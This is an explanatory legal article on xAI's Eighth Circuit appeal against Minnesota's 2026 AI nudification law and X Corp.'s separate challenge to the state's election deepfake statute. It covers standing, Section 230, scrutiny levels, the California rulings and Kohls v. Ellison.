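# Musk's Challenge to Minnesota's Deepfake Law at the Eighth Circuit

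## Minnesota's two deepfake laws and the legal terms in dispute

As of November 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit is reviewing a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, to a 2026 Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a realistic fake nude. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and Grok Imagine, a tool for generating and editing images and video. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit paused enforcement for the length of the appeal, CBS News reported in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Legal scholar Jeff Kosseff wrote in the Lawfare article *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (2026) that the dispute may soon clarify how far government can regulate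 AI, and in particular what an AI company must know before it is liable.

Minnesota's election deepfake law, a 2023 criminal statute on spreading realistic fake media to influence an election, is separate from the law under review here. X Corp., the Musk company that runs the social network X, is challenging the election law in another lawsuit. The two laws are easy to confuse because both concern deepfakes, meaning images, video or audio that software has made or altered so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. A Musk company is suing over each, and the defendant in both suits is Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison. The Eighth Circuit ruled on the election law in February 2026, but in a case brought by other plaintiffs, *Kohls v. Ellison*, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) describes.

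The provisions in the table below come from the statutes themselves, the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* and *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*.

| | Election deepfake law | Nudification law |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Minnesota Statutes § 609.771 | Minnesota Statutes § 325E.91 (HF 1606) |
| Year | 2023, amended 2024 | 2026 |
| Civil or criminal | Criminal | Civil |
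| Who is liable | Anyone who spreads a deepfake or makes an agreement to spread one | Whoever owns or controls a service that lets users nudify an image, and anyone who advertises such a service |
| State of mind required | Knowledge or reckless disregard that the item is a deepfake, plus intent to injure a candidate or influence an election | None stated |
| Penalty | Ordinarily up to 90 days in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both; up to five years, $10,000, or both for a repeat offense within five years | Up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use; the person depicted can also sue for damages |
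| Musk company suing | X Corp. | xAI |
| Court | US District Court for the District of Minnesota | Eighth Circuit, on appeal from the same district court |
| Status | In force; latest reported ruling in X Corp.'s suit dates from December 2025 | Enforcement on hold since October 2, 2026 |

The 2023 act that created the election offense, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370*, also made it a crime to spread deepfake sexual images of people without their consent, and gave victims a right to sue. The nudification law adds liability for the company whose software made the image. Levy and Ortutay, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning ‘nudification’ technology* (2026), a report for the Associated Press, noted that state and federal laws on sexual deepfakes typically penalize the people who use the tools rather than the toolmakers.

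### The parties and the courts

X Corp. and xAI belong to the same corporate family. xAI bought X in March 2025 in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion, according to Fortune (2026). In February 2026, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced that it was acquiring xAI, as Tamsut reported in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (2026). Some months later SpaceX retired the xAI brand, and the business now operates as SpaceXAI (*xAI Becomes SpaceXAI as Musk Completes the Rebrand*). The plaintiff in the nudification case is therefore called X.AI LLC in the court papers, xAI in most reporting, and sometimes SpaceXAI.

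X Corp. and xAI share an owner, but their lawsuits challenge different laws. X Corp. runs a platform where users post material that may have come from anywhere, and it is challenging a law on spreading deepfakes. The law xAI is challenging covers supplying tools that make such images, as xAI does.

The companies are suing Ellison "in his official capacity", which means they want an order against the office that would enforce the laws, not money from Ellison personally. Under the nudification law, the attorney general can sue for the $500,000 penalties. Under the election deepfake law, the attorney general, local prosecutors, candidates and the person depicted can all ask a court to stop a violation.

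Both suits began in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, the state's federal trial court. Judge Laura Provinzino has X Corp.'s case and Judge Donovan Frank has xAI's. The losing party can appeal to the Eighth Circuit, which sits in St. Louis and hears appeals from Minnesota and six other states. Its published decisions bind the federal trial courts in all seven.

Most appeals have to wait until the trial court has finished with a case. Federal law makes an exception for rulings that grant or refuse a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops enforcement of a law while the lawsuit against it is decided. xAI's case reached the Eighth Circuit through that exception. On September 4 Judge Frank refused the company a preliminary injunction, and its lawyers filed notice of an appeal, MPR News (2026) reported. He had not decided whether the law violates the First Amendment,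 according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The appeal concerns the refused injunction, and the lawsuit itself remains in the district court, where the state was also asking for its dismissal at the time of the ruling.

X Corp.'s suit has seen less activity. The latest item on Law360's case page for *X Corp. v. Ellison* is a December 3, 2025, report that Judge Provinzino ruled against the company.

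### How courts test a law that restricts speech

A court hearing a First Amendment claim first asks whether the law restricts speech at all. A ban on selling pamphlets does, unlike a ban on selling lock picks. Minnesota maintains that offering an image generator is closer to selling lock picks.

If the law does restrict speech, much depends on whether it is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law restricts speech because of what it communicates, while a content-neutral law restricts it for some other reason, such as noise. For example, a city ban on loudspeakers in residential streets after 10 p.m. is content-neutral because it applies regardless of what the loudspeakers broadcast. If the city banned only loudspeakers that carry election speeches, the rule would be content-based.

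Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, which few survive. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it as well. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out this test, under which a law must promote a substantial government interest that the state would achieve less effectively without it, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The city's general rule on loudspeakers would probably pass, since residents need sleep and speakers have the rest of the day. Its rule on election speeches would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny, because a limit on volume would protect sleep just as well without singling out campaigns.

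xAI wants strict scrutiny, on the ground that the nudification law applies or does not apply according to what an image shows. Minnesota answers that the law regulates a feature of a tool, so that intermediate scrutiny is the most a court should apply, and that the law would survive either test.

A plaintiff also has to choose how much of the law to attack. An as-applied challenge is a claim that the law cannot constitutionally apply to the plaintiff's own conduct, while a facial challenge is a claim that the law is invalid in general. Suppose a town requires a permit for any gathering in its park and fines a couple for an unlicensed picnic. The couple could argue that the rule cannot constitutionally apply to a picnic for two, which would leave it in force for a march of five thousand. Or they could argue that the rule is void for everybody. A successful facial challenge would have a broader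 effect, but it is much harder to win. Outside free-speech cases, the challenger generally has to show that the law would be invalid in all circumstances.

In free-speech cases, the doctrine of overbreadth lowers that bar. A law is overbroad if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. For example, a law against threats that punished "any alarming statement" would cover real threats, which the First Amendment does not protect, but also storm warnings, horror novels and much political campaigning, so a court could strike it down. The doctrine exists because of the chilling effect of broad laws, which is that people who cannot tell whether a law covers them may keep quiet about things they have a right to say. xAI relies on overbreadth. Levy and Ortutay reported that one of its objections is that the nudification law covers images the depicted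 person agreed to, and even images people make of themselves. Even with the lower bar, facial challenges are "hard to win", as the Supreme Court put it in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes against the company.

Standing determines who may bring a claim, regardless of the law's merits. A plaintiff must have suffered an injury of its own or credibly face one, and a company that is unlikely to break a law generally has no such injury. X Corp. argued that the election deepfake law conflicts with Section 230, a federal statute that gives internet platforms broad immunity for what their users post. Without deciding whether it does, Judge Provinzino held that X Corp. lacked standing to raise the point because nothing in its papers showed that it ever spreads deepfakes to sway an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To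 Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

Plaintiffs must also ordinarily rely on their own rights. Overbreadth is a partial exception, since it can allow a plaintiff to invoke the speech rights of people who are not in court. The parties dispute whether xAI may invoke its users' rights. Minnesota says it may not, because the company forbids those users to nudify real people and so has interests opposed to theirs.

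### Blocking a law before the case is over

A constitutional lawsuit can take years, and a preliminary injunction is a bet on how it will end. In the Eighth Circuit judges weigh four factors, which come from a 1981 decision, *Dataphase v. C L Systems*:

1. how likely the plaintiff is to win the case in the end;
2. whether the plaintiff faces irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later judgment or payment could not put right;
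3. how that harm compares with the harm that the order would do to others;
4. the public interest.

Suppose a landlord is about to demolish a house, and the tenant has a lease with five years left. The tenant will probably win the case because of the lease. Money can't bring the house back, whereas a refund could make up for a rent increase. A few months' delay would do the landlord little harm, and the public has no stake in a quick demolition unless the house is about to fall into the street. A court would therefore probably order the landlord to wait until the case is decided.

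The test changes in two ways when a plaintiff asks a court to suspend a state law. The third and fourth factors merge, because the state's interest and the public's are treated as the same. The plaintiff must also show that it is likely to win, while in other cases a fair chance may be enough. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites the Eighth Circuit's explanation in a 2008 abortion case that this standard is higher because courts should not lightly suspend laws made through a democratic process.

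A temporary restraining order is an emergency measure that preserves the status quo until the judge can consider a preliminary injunction. An injunction pending appeal lasts only while a higher court considers the case. xAI asked Judge Frank for all three orders and got none. The Eighth Circuit itself issued the injunction pending appeal that now stops enforcement, in a one-sentence order that gives no reasons.

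### What a defendant has to know

Scienter is the state of mind that a law requires before it imposes liability. One hypothetical case can show how the four levels that matter here differ. A person owns a photo-editing website, and a customer uploads a picture of a colleague to it. The site returns a realistic fake nude.

Under strict liability, the owner is liable simply because the site produced the image, even if the owner had never heard of this customer, had forbidden such uses, and had installed a filter that stops nearly all of them.

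Negligence requires more, because the owner is liable only for failing to take reasonable care. An example is opening the site with no filter when any sensible person in the business would have foreseen what some customers would do. An owner who never thought about the danger is at fault for not having done so.

Recklessness requires that the owner was aware of the danger and went ahead anyway. For instance, an owner might have read weeks of complaints about fake nudes, understood that there would be more, and changed nothing.

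Knowledge is the most demanding of the four, because the owner is liable only if they knew that this customer was using the site to make fake nude images of this colleague.

The nudification law contains no state-of-mind wording. In an interview for MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, Kosseff called it "basically" strict liability, the bottom of the scale, since a provider could owe the penalty even if it had tried to prevent the image. By contrast, Levy and Ortutay reported that a 2025 Texas law makes a website or app owner liable if it knew that the person depicted had not consented, or if it fails to take the image down promptly once told. The level chosen also affects lawful speech, because a company can protect itself under a negligence rule by being careful, while under strict liability its only sure protection is a perfect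 filter or withdrawal of the tool. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users for fear of fines, according to MPR News.

The election deepfake law originally required only negligence. Its 2023 text, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, covered a person who "knows or reasonably should know" that an item is a deepfake. The legislature amended the law in 2024 to require knowledge or reckless disregard. A campaign volunteer who forwards a fake video of a rival candidate after a careless look, sincerely believing it to be real, could have met the 2023 standard but does not meet the current one. Prosecutors must also prove that the sender intended to injure a candidate or influence the election result, which is a separate question from whether the sender knew the video was fake.

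## X's lawsuit against the election deepfake law

### What the law prohibits

The sender's state of mind is only part of what a prosecutor must prove under the election deepfake law. The current text of § 609.771, as the Minnesota Legislature publishes it, creates a crime with six elements:

1. The defendant disseminated an item, or made a contract or other agreement to disseminate it.
2. The item is a "deep fake" under the statute's own definition.
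3. The defendant knew that it was one, or acted with reckless disregard about whether it was.
4. The person it depicts did not consent to the dissemination.
5. The defendant intended to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election.
6. The dissemination took place in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or after absentee voting had begun for a primary or general election.

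The law defines a deep fake as a video, sound recording, photograph or similar item that meets two conditions. It must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the individual in it really said or did what it shows, and making it must have depended substantially on technical means rather than on someone's ability to impersonate that individual. A comedian's radio impression of the governor is therefore outside the law, however convincing, while a cloned voice reading the same script could be covered. The definition does not mention AI, so a skilled edit made with older software could also qualify.

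The statute has no exception for satire, but its realism condition excludes some parody, because a clip that no reasonable person would take for real footage is not a deep fake. Whether a clip meets that condition can depend on a label. If a satirist posts a convincing fake of a Senate candidate with the word "parody" across the bottom, the post probably falls outside the definition. If a stranger then crops out the label and reposts the otherwise identical clip, the copy probably falls within it.

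The person in the clip does not have to be a candidate. The law could cover a fake recording of a county official announcing that a polling place has closed, if whoever spread it meant to change the election result. It does not cover clips made with the consent of the person depicted, so a campaign may use AI to make its own candidate speak fluent Hmong but may not fake an opponent's speech without permission.

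The law's state-of-mind requirements rule out strict liability. It applies to a person who "knows or acts with reckless disregard about whether the item being disseminated" is fake, and a separate clause requires "the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election". A television station that shows a fake to debunk it knows it is fake, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the station meant to sway the election.

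The law was originally broader in some ways. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (2023) contains the original text. The legislature rewrote much of it a year later in an elections bill, HF 4772. The revised offense and penalties apply to crimes committed on or after July 1, 2024, according to AGORA's *Minnesota House Bill 4772*, an unofficial copy in a database of AI legislation.

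| | 2023 text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the item is fake | "knows or reasonably should know" | Knowledge or reckless disregard |
| Time window | 90 days before an election | 90 days before a party nominating convention, or after absentee voting starts |
| Broadcasters and cable systems | No exception | Exempt if federal law requires them to carry a candidate's deepfake |
| Convicted candidates | No loss of office | Candidates for state or local office forfeit the nomination or office |
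| Court orders against a violation | Injunctions | Injunctions and other equitable relief |

Minnesota opens absentee voting 46 days before a state general election, so the law now covers about half as much of the fall campaign as before. It now also covers the run-up to party conventions, which can take place months before anyone votes. The statute does not mention social media companies and gives them no exception like the one for broadcasters.

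An intent to cause violence or bodily harm raises the maximum penalty for a first offense to 364 days in jail and a $3,000 fine. Politicians may have more to fear from the forfeiture clause, which requires the court to declare that a convicted candidate has lost the nomination or office. The clause does not apply to candidates for Congress, although the offense covers deepfakes about federal elections. Anyone convicted, candidate or not, also becomes ineligible for appointment to a range of public offices.

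Officials and certain private parties, including a candidate whom a deepfake is likely to injure, can ask a court for an injunction against anyone "reasonably believed to be about to violate" the law. They don't have to wait for a conviction, and the candidate doesn't need a prosecutor's approval. This is one reason a platform might worry about the law even if it never expects a criminal charge.

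### What X Corp. argues

X Corp. sued on April 23, 2025. It asked the court to declare that the law violates the First Amendment and Minnesota's constitution, that it is too vague, and that Section 230 overrides it, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). The advocacy group Public Citizen counted at least 22 states with some ban on election deepfakes by then. X Corp. said it was the only social media platform challenging Minnesota's law, Newsday reported.

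Much of the complaint concerns what platforms will do when they cannot tell whether a video is real. Bloomberg Law's *X Sues Minnesota Over State Law Regulating Election Deepfakes* (2025) quotes X Corp.'s claim that the law "provides enormous incentives" to censor protected speech. For example, a video of a candidate insulting veterans might appear two days before an election, and the candidate might call it a fake, with no way for anyone to check in time. Minnesota's law imposes no penalty on the platform for removing the video if it is genuine, but someone may accuse the company of a crime for leaving it up if it is fake. X Corp. predicted that platforms would respond by removing "any content that presents a close call", as LegalReader's *Elon Musk’s X Sues Minnesota Over 2023 Deepfake Law* (2025) recounts, and that voters would lose genuine political speech along with the fakes.

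The intent requirement weakens this argument. A platform that leaves the video up because it cannot tell whether it is real, and does not want to affect the election, commits no offense. But the complaint also mentions "costly lawsuits", and that argument is stronger. The candidate could seek a court order against X Corp. the same afternoon. The company might well win by showing that it did not intend to influence the election, but it would have to hire lawyers and make that case in the last hours of a campaign, which would cost more than deleting the video.

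Challengers of the law have also accused the state of taking sides. MediaPost's *Musk's X Corp. Sues Minnesota Over Deep Fake Law* quotes their objection that the law prohibits content meant to "injure" a candidate while allowing flattering depictions, and exempts whatever a candidate has approved. Viewpoint discrimination of that kind is especially hard to defend under the First Amendment. But the description does not quite fit the statute, which also covers deepfakes intended to influence the result of an election. A supporter who tried to win votes by spreading, without the candidate's permission, a fake video of the candidate rescuing a child would meet that part of the definition of the crime. The objection about consent is stronger, because a candidate could approve a flattering deepfake and would hardly approve a damaging one.

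X Corp. claims that the law is too vague. A criminal law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids. The challengers quoted by MediaPost said that subjective terms such as "realistic" and "reasonable person" would "invite discriminatory enforcement". An official might, for example, find a fake convincing when it shows an ally but obviously absurd when it shows an opponent. However, juries routinely apply reasonable-person tests, including in negligence and self-defense cases, and a requirement of knowledge or recklessness protects people who honestly misjudge what the law covers.

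Finally, the company argued that it already deals with the problem. Its Community Notes feature lets users attach context to a misleading post, and X Corp. described its checks as "robust", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk's X lawsuit alleges Minnesota's 'deepfake' ban censors free speech*. If a court applied strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain why a note under the video would not protect voters as well as a criminal penalty does. Some viewers, however, will have seen the video before a note appears.

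Newsday reported Minnesota's defense that the law is a legitimate and constitutional response to the threat from deepfakes and that limits on its scope protect satire and parody. In a statement that Fortune published, X Corp. warned that the law would criminalize harmless election speech, "including humor". The two sides are partly talking about different material. The law's realism condition protects obvious jokes but offers less protection to satire designed to look real at first.

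### Section 230

The remaining claim rests on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, and does not depend on whether the deepfakes have any value as speech. Section 230's central provision bars courts from treating an internet service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user of X posts a false story that ruins a restaurant, the owner can sue the user but generally not X Corp. Another provision forbids states to impose liability under any state law inconsistent with this immunity, and makes no exception for criminal laws. The immunity would not cover a deepfake that X Corp.'s own staff made and posted.

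In an interview for MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein said that states may regulate the individuals who create and spread deepfakes, but only the federal government may regulate the platforms. If he is right, Minnesota could prosecute a campaign consultant for posting a deepfake, but Section 230 would stop it from prosecuting X Corp. for hosting the same post.

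A defender of the law could reply that, because the law requires intent, a platform that deliberately kept a fake online to swing an election would be held responsible for its own purpose and not merely for what a user said. Courts have usually been unreceptive to such arguments and have generally held that a platform keeps its immunity even after it learns that a post is unlawful, because deciding whether to take a post down is what publishers do. Still, wanting a fake to change an election is worse than knowing that it exists, and a court might treat the two differently.

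Rozenshtein expected courts to strike the Minnesota law down, according to Newsday. The law professor Eric Goldman is just as critical of such laws but much less hopeful about the courts. *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* is his survey of recent rulings, including X Corp.'s case. In it, he described a "flood of misguided state Internet censorship laws" and predicted that the Supreme Court would not stop them. As evidence, he cited two 2025 decisions in which the justices sided with the government, one on the law against TikTok and one on age checks for pornography sites.

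### Why the judge did not decide the Section 230 claim

On July 3, 2025, Judge Provinzino put X Corp.'s constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit ruled in *Kohls v. Ellison*, another challenge to the same law that was already on appeal (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). She let the Section 230 claim go ahead and gave both sides 30 days to file motions for judgment on the pleadings. On such a motion, the judge decides a claim from the complaint and the answer alone, before anyone has gathered evidence. X Corp. filed its motion in August.

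On December 2, Provinzino ruled that X Corp. lacked standing to bring the claim. Nobody had prosecuted the company, so it had to show that it was likely to do something the law forbids. In the passages of the order that Goldman reproduces, Provinzino goes through the elements of the crime and finds the company's filings inadequate on three points.

Provinzino could not conclude from the pleadings that X Corp. spreads deepfakes knowingly or recklessly. X Corp. had mentioned its own detection technology and its partnerships with outside organizations, but nothing in the pleadings showed that either had ever produced a report of a deepfake.

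X Corp.'s allegations fell even further short on intent. Provinzino wrote that the company "is agnostic about a user's motivation for disseminating the deepfake" and had never alleged that it leaves deepfakes online to hurt a particular candidate. Its lawyer conceded at the hearing that the pleadings did not show that intent, according to MediaPost. X Corp. had also presented Community Notes as proof that it takes deepfakes seriously, but Provinzino thought the feature showed that the company plays an "uninvolved, backseat role" and leaves the problem to its users.

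The remaining issue was the part of the law about agreements to disseminate deepfakes. X Corp.'s terms of service are a contract with every user, under which the company publishes what they post. Provinzino answered that neither the company nor its users enter into that contract to spread deepfakes. Otherwise, almost any website that hosts other people's videos would have made an illegal agreement in advance.

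Press accounts conflict on what the order did. MediaPost reported that Provinzino threw out the Section 230 claim. Weld (2025), in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, described only the denial of X Corp.'s request for a favorable ruling, which would leave the claim pending. The court wrote that it "cannot conclude as a matter of law" that X Corp. had made its case. That wording fits a denied motion, but courts often also dismiss a claim when they find that the plaintiff lacks standing. FindLaw wrote that the judge had dismissed a Fourteenth Amendment claim, which is probably a mistake, since the constitutional claims were on hold and the motion concerned Section 230. All three accounts agree that X Corp. lost for lack of standing, and both MediaPost and FindLaw reported that the First Amendment claim survived.

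Under the ruling, X Corp. weakens its own standing when it presents itself as a neutral host, because a neutral host has less reason to fear the law. To fix this directly, it would have to allege that it knowingly spreads fakes to influence elections, which no company wants to say in a court filing. But a plaintiff challenging a law in advance does not normally have to confess to a future crime. It can be enough that the law arguably covers what the plaintiff does and that officials might well enforce it. X Corp. could try to show, for example, that an official or a candidate had accused it of keeping a fake online for political reasons.

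### The California rulings

Four months earlier, X Corp. had won on Section 230 grounds against a California law, AB 2655, that was structured quite differently. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, as the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* describes. It also required them to label such content and monitor for it. X Corp. could show that the law applied to it without proving anything about its own motives.

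Judge John Mendez, of the federal trial court in Sacramento, ruled against California on August 5, 2025, and denied the state's own request for judgment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez said the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos" and gave no opinion on free speech. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), dated August 20, declares that Section 230 overrides the law as applied to X Corp. and the video site Rumble. The declaration formally concerns those two companies, but its reasoning extends to every platform because it is based on both being providers of an "interactive computer service", the term Section 230 uses for websites and online services generally.

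California appealed. In 2026 X Corp., Rumble, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and others were asking a federal appeals court to keep the block in place, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. X Corp. argues in its brief, available from the law firm Cahill, that serious Section 230 problems were acknowledged in the legislature's own records before the law passed.

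Mendez struck down a companion law, AB 2839, on August 29, 2025, this time on First Amendment grounds. AB 2839 restricted deceptive election content itself, so it is the more similar of the two to Minnesota's law. Goldman quotes the central finding that it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker". Mendez accepted that the state could punish some of what AB 2839 covered, such as defamation and fraud, but he found the law overbroad because it also penalized so much protected speech that the unlawful applications would regularly outweigh the lawful ones. He was especially critical of its treatment of satire, which had to carry a disclaimer that "would kill the joke".

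Minnesota could distinguish its law from AB 2839 on some of these points, because § 609.771 requires no disclaimer and does not cover parody that a reasonable person would recognize as fake. The state would have more trouble with the finding on content, since its law also singles out speech about elections. A California trial judge's decision does not bind a court in Minnesota, though the court may adopt its reasoning.

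X Corp. has therefore won on Section 230 in California but has no ruling on it in Minnesota. The two results are consistent, because Mendez decided whether federal law overrides a state law that plainly applied to X Corp., while Provinzino did not reach the conflict between the statutes.

### The amended complaint

X Corp. has since amended its complaint. On September 21, Rothauser (2026) reported for Law360 that Ellison had asked the court to dismiss the new version too, arguing that the company still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution. No decision on that request had been reported by early December 2026. Provinzino had put X Corp.'s constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit decided the *Kohls* appeal, which it did in February.

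A record of prosecutions under the law would make the threat to X Corp. easier to believe. The available reports on the lawsuit mention none, though there could have been a county court case that attracted little notice.

Dismissal would give X Corp. some reassurance, because the attorney general would have persuaded a federal judge that the company has little to fear from his office. But Ellison cannot speak for others who can bring actions under the law, including county and city attorneys and a candidate who finds a damaging video on X. If one of them sued, X Corp. could raise Section 230 as a defense without having to establish standing, because a defendant does not need to prove that someone might sue it.

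## What the Eighth Circuit decided about election speech in 2026

The *Kohls* appeal, which had kept X Corp.'s constitutional claims on hold, ended in February 2026 without a decision on whether the election deepfake law is constitutional. Six months later, other Eighth Circuit judges ordered an injunction against a different Minnesota law on election falsehoods. Their reasoning is the best available guide to how the deepfake law might fare in court.

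### The Harris parody

Christopher Kohls earns his living making political videos under the name Mr Reagan. On July 26, 2024, he posted a mock advertisement for then-Vice President Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. It mixed clips of her real speeches with an AI imitation of her voice, which called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and thanked Joe Biden for teaching her to hide her incompetence. The YouTube title was "Kamala Harris Ad PARODY", and a notice on the page disclosed that the sound or visuals were edited or digitally generated, but the video itself had no label.

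Elon Musk reposted the video on X with the comment "This is amazing" and did not mention parody. It drew more than 100 million views, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Opening Brief of Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson* (Seaton, Dickey and colleagues, 2025). Mary Franson, a Republican state representative in Minnesota, shared Musk's post the next day, also without a label. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota complained that the video broke X's own rules on manipulated media. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, promised to outlaw such videos and soon signed two bills. One was AB 2839, which Judge Mendez ruled against in 2025 in a case Kohls had brought.

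While preparing that case, Kohls learned of Minnesota's law. On September 27, 2024, he and Franson sued Ellison and the county attorney of Douglas County, where Franson lives. They asked for a preliminary injunction two weeks later. Judge Provinzino denied the request on January 10, 2025, and they appealed.

### Why the label protected Kohls but not Franson

Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *Kohls v. Ellison*, issued on February 9, 2026, and Judges James Loken and Duane Benton joined it. He began with standing. Like X Corp., the plaintiffs challenged the law before anyone had tried to enforce it against them, so they had to show a credible threat of prosecution. Colloton (2026) wrote that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must also make a "clear showing" that standing is likely.

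Kohls's challenge failed because he labeled his videos as parody. Colloton reasoned that a creator who does this tells viewers not to take the video as fact. Kohls's labeled videos therefore did not meet the statute's realism condition, and he had no reason to fear prosecution for them.

Kohls had two fallback arguments, and both failed for lack of evidence. He said he also posted videos without labels, but he had not shown the trial court any. He also argued that fear of the law would stop other people from sharing his work, which would cost him income. Colloton accepted that such an injury can sometimes support standing. But Kohls had not identified any lost income or anyone whom the law had deterred from sharing his work, and X users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

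Franson did have standing, because her post had no label. Minnesota argued that no reasonable person would believe the video even without one, presumably because candidates do not insult themselves in their advertisements. Colloton replied that the state's own expert had described deepfakes as so plausible that users often cannot tell them from real footage. A governor and a US senator had also considered this video realistic. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Provinzino had called the video a "closer call" than another item Franson shared, a picture of Governor Tim Walz waving so hard that his forearms flew off.

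The same video was therefore legal on Kohls's page and arguably a crime on Franson's. That result makes sense if a court looks at what viewers see each time someone posts the video, since people who would recognize it as fake in one post may be fooled by it in another.

In *Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, Schulman, Bednarz and colleagues (2026) answered for the plaintiffs that the statute concerns the video itself, not its context, and that words beside a video cannot change how realistic it is. The statute's text gives them some support, since it prohibits spreading an "item" that is a deep fake, which suggests that an item's status does not depend on where it appears. Two legal groups that litigate free-speech cases, the Southeastern Legal Foundation and the Liberty Justice Center, backed the plaintiffs. In *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae*, their lawyers, Stephens,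 O'Leary and Dickey (2026), said that the panel had invented a parody exception the legislature never wrote. They argued that "realistic" refers to technical quality, because the other half of the definition concerns the technical means used to make the fake. Dickey had previously represented Kohls and Franson.

The debate in the legislature helps the plaintiffs less than they suggest. Seaton and colleagues cited the bill's chief author in the House, who had mentioned fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest and said that many people would believe them even if the creator was joking. But the panel exempted only posts that tell the viewer, in a way a reasonable person would notice, that the footage is fake. Franson's post contained the same joke as Kohls's and got no protection. The plaintiffs also cited Klobuchar's and Newsom's reactions as proof that Kohls's video could deceive people, but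 Provinzino treated those reactions as responses to Musk's unlabeled copy.

The plaintiffs had a better argument about the legal test. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court required only that a law "arguably" forbid what the plaintiff wants to say. It is at least arguable whether a title can take a video outside Minnesota's definition, but Colloton simply concluded that Kohls's videos were not deep fakes. Schulman and colleagues listed six other federal appeals courts that use the more generous test, and noted that a federal judge in Hawaii had applied it in January 2026, when the satirical site The Babylon Bee won an injunction against that state's deepfake law. Provinzino had written in X Corp.'s case that it was "not entirely clear" which test the Eighth Circuit follows.

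Kohls lost, but on a ground that gave him a federal appeals court's opinion that his labeled videos are legal. That protection is incomplete. Federal judges do not have the final say on what a state's criminal law means, so a county attorney could still bring a charge and ask Minnesota's courts to read the statute differently. The legislature could also rewrite the definition. People who share his videos remain exposed unless they add labels of their own. After *Kohls*, a cautious person in Minnesota has a strong reason to add a label even though it can spoil the joke, which was Mendez's objection to California's compulsory disclaimer.

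### The sixteen-month delay

Franson could sue, but she did not get an injunction. The legislature passed the law in May 2023, and she asked the court to block it in October 2024. Provinzino found that her delay of more than 16 months undercut her claim of irreparable harm. The Eighth Circuit reviewed that finding only for abuse of discretion, so it could uphold the decision without agreeing that it was the best one.

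Franson argued that the time should be counted from July 2024, when the amended law took effect. Colloton replied that the amendments changed only the law's timing and penalties, and that her posts were arguably illegal from the beginning. He overlooked the change to the state-of-mind requirement, which Provinzino had listed. But that change narrowed the law, so it would not have given Franson a new reason to sue.

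She also pointed out that there were no federal elections in 2023. But there were state and local elections, and the habit of sharing such videos that she had described wasn't limited to national politics. Finally, she cited the Supreme Court's statement that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury. Colloton replied that the Court also expects "reasonable diligence" from people who seek preliminary injunctions, including in First Amendment cases.

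Franson had voted for the law. Provinzino treated this as a second reason to refuse the injunction, calling the harm "self-inflicted". Seaton and colleagues explained that the bill was mainly about sexual deepfakes, that Franson strongly supported those parts, and that only one member of either house voted against it. Colloton mentioned the vote only as evidence that she knew about the law in May 2023. His use of the vote is fairer, since legislators often have to accept a bad clause to pass an otherwise good bill.

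Schulman and colleagues objected that a plaintiff's delay should matter only if it is too late to prevent the harm. In their example, a law banning a book is as harmful three years after it passes as it ever was, and waiting should count against a plaintiff only if someone has destroyed all the copies in the meantime. This is a good argument about a law that applies again in every election, but a plaintiff who has lived with a law for 16 months can usually wait until a court has decided whether it is valid.

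The plaintiffs had also slowed their own case by agreeing with the defendants to pause it during the appeal, which took a year. Colloton noted that the case could probably have moved toward a final decision in that time. The plaintiffs' lawyer told the judges they wanted "guidance" on the constitutional question, but Colloton wrote that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" it does not need to give. Provinzino may still consider new evidence about Kohls's standing, and she may grant Franson a permanent injunction at the end of the case despite the delay.

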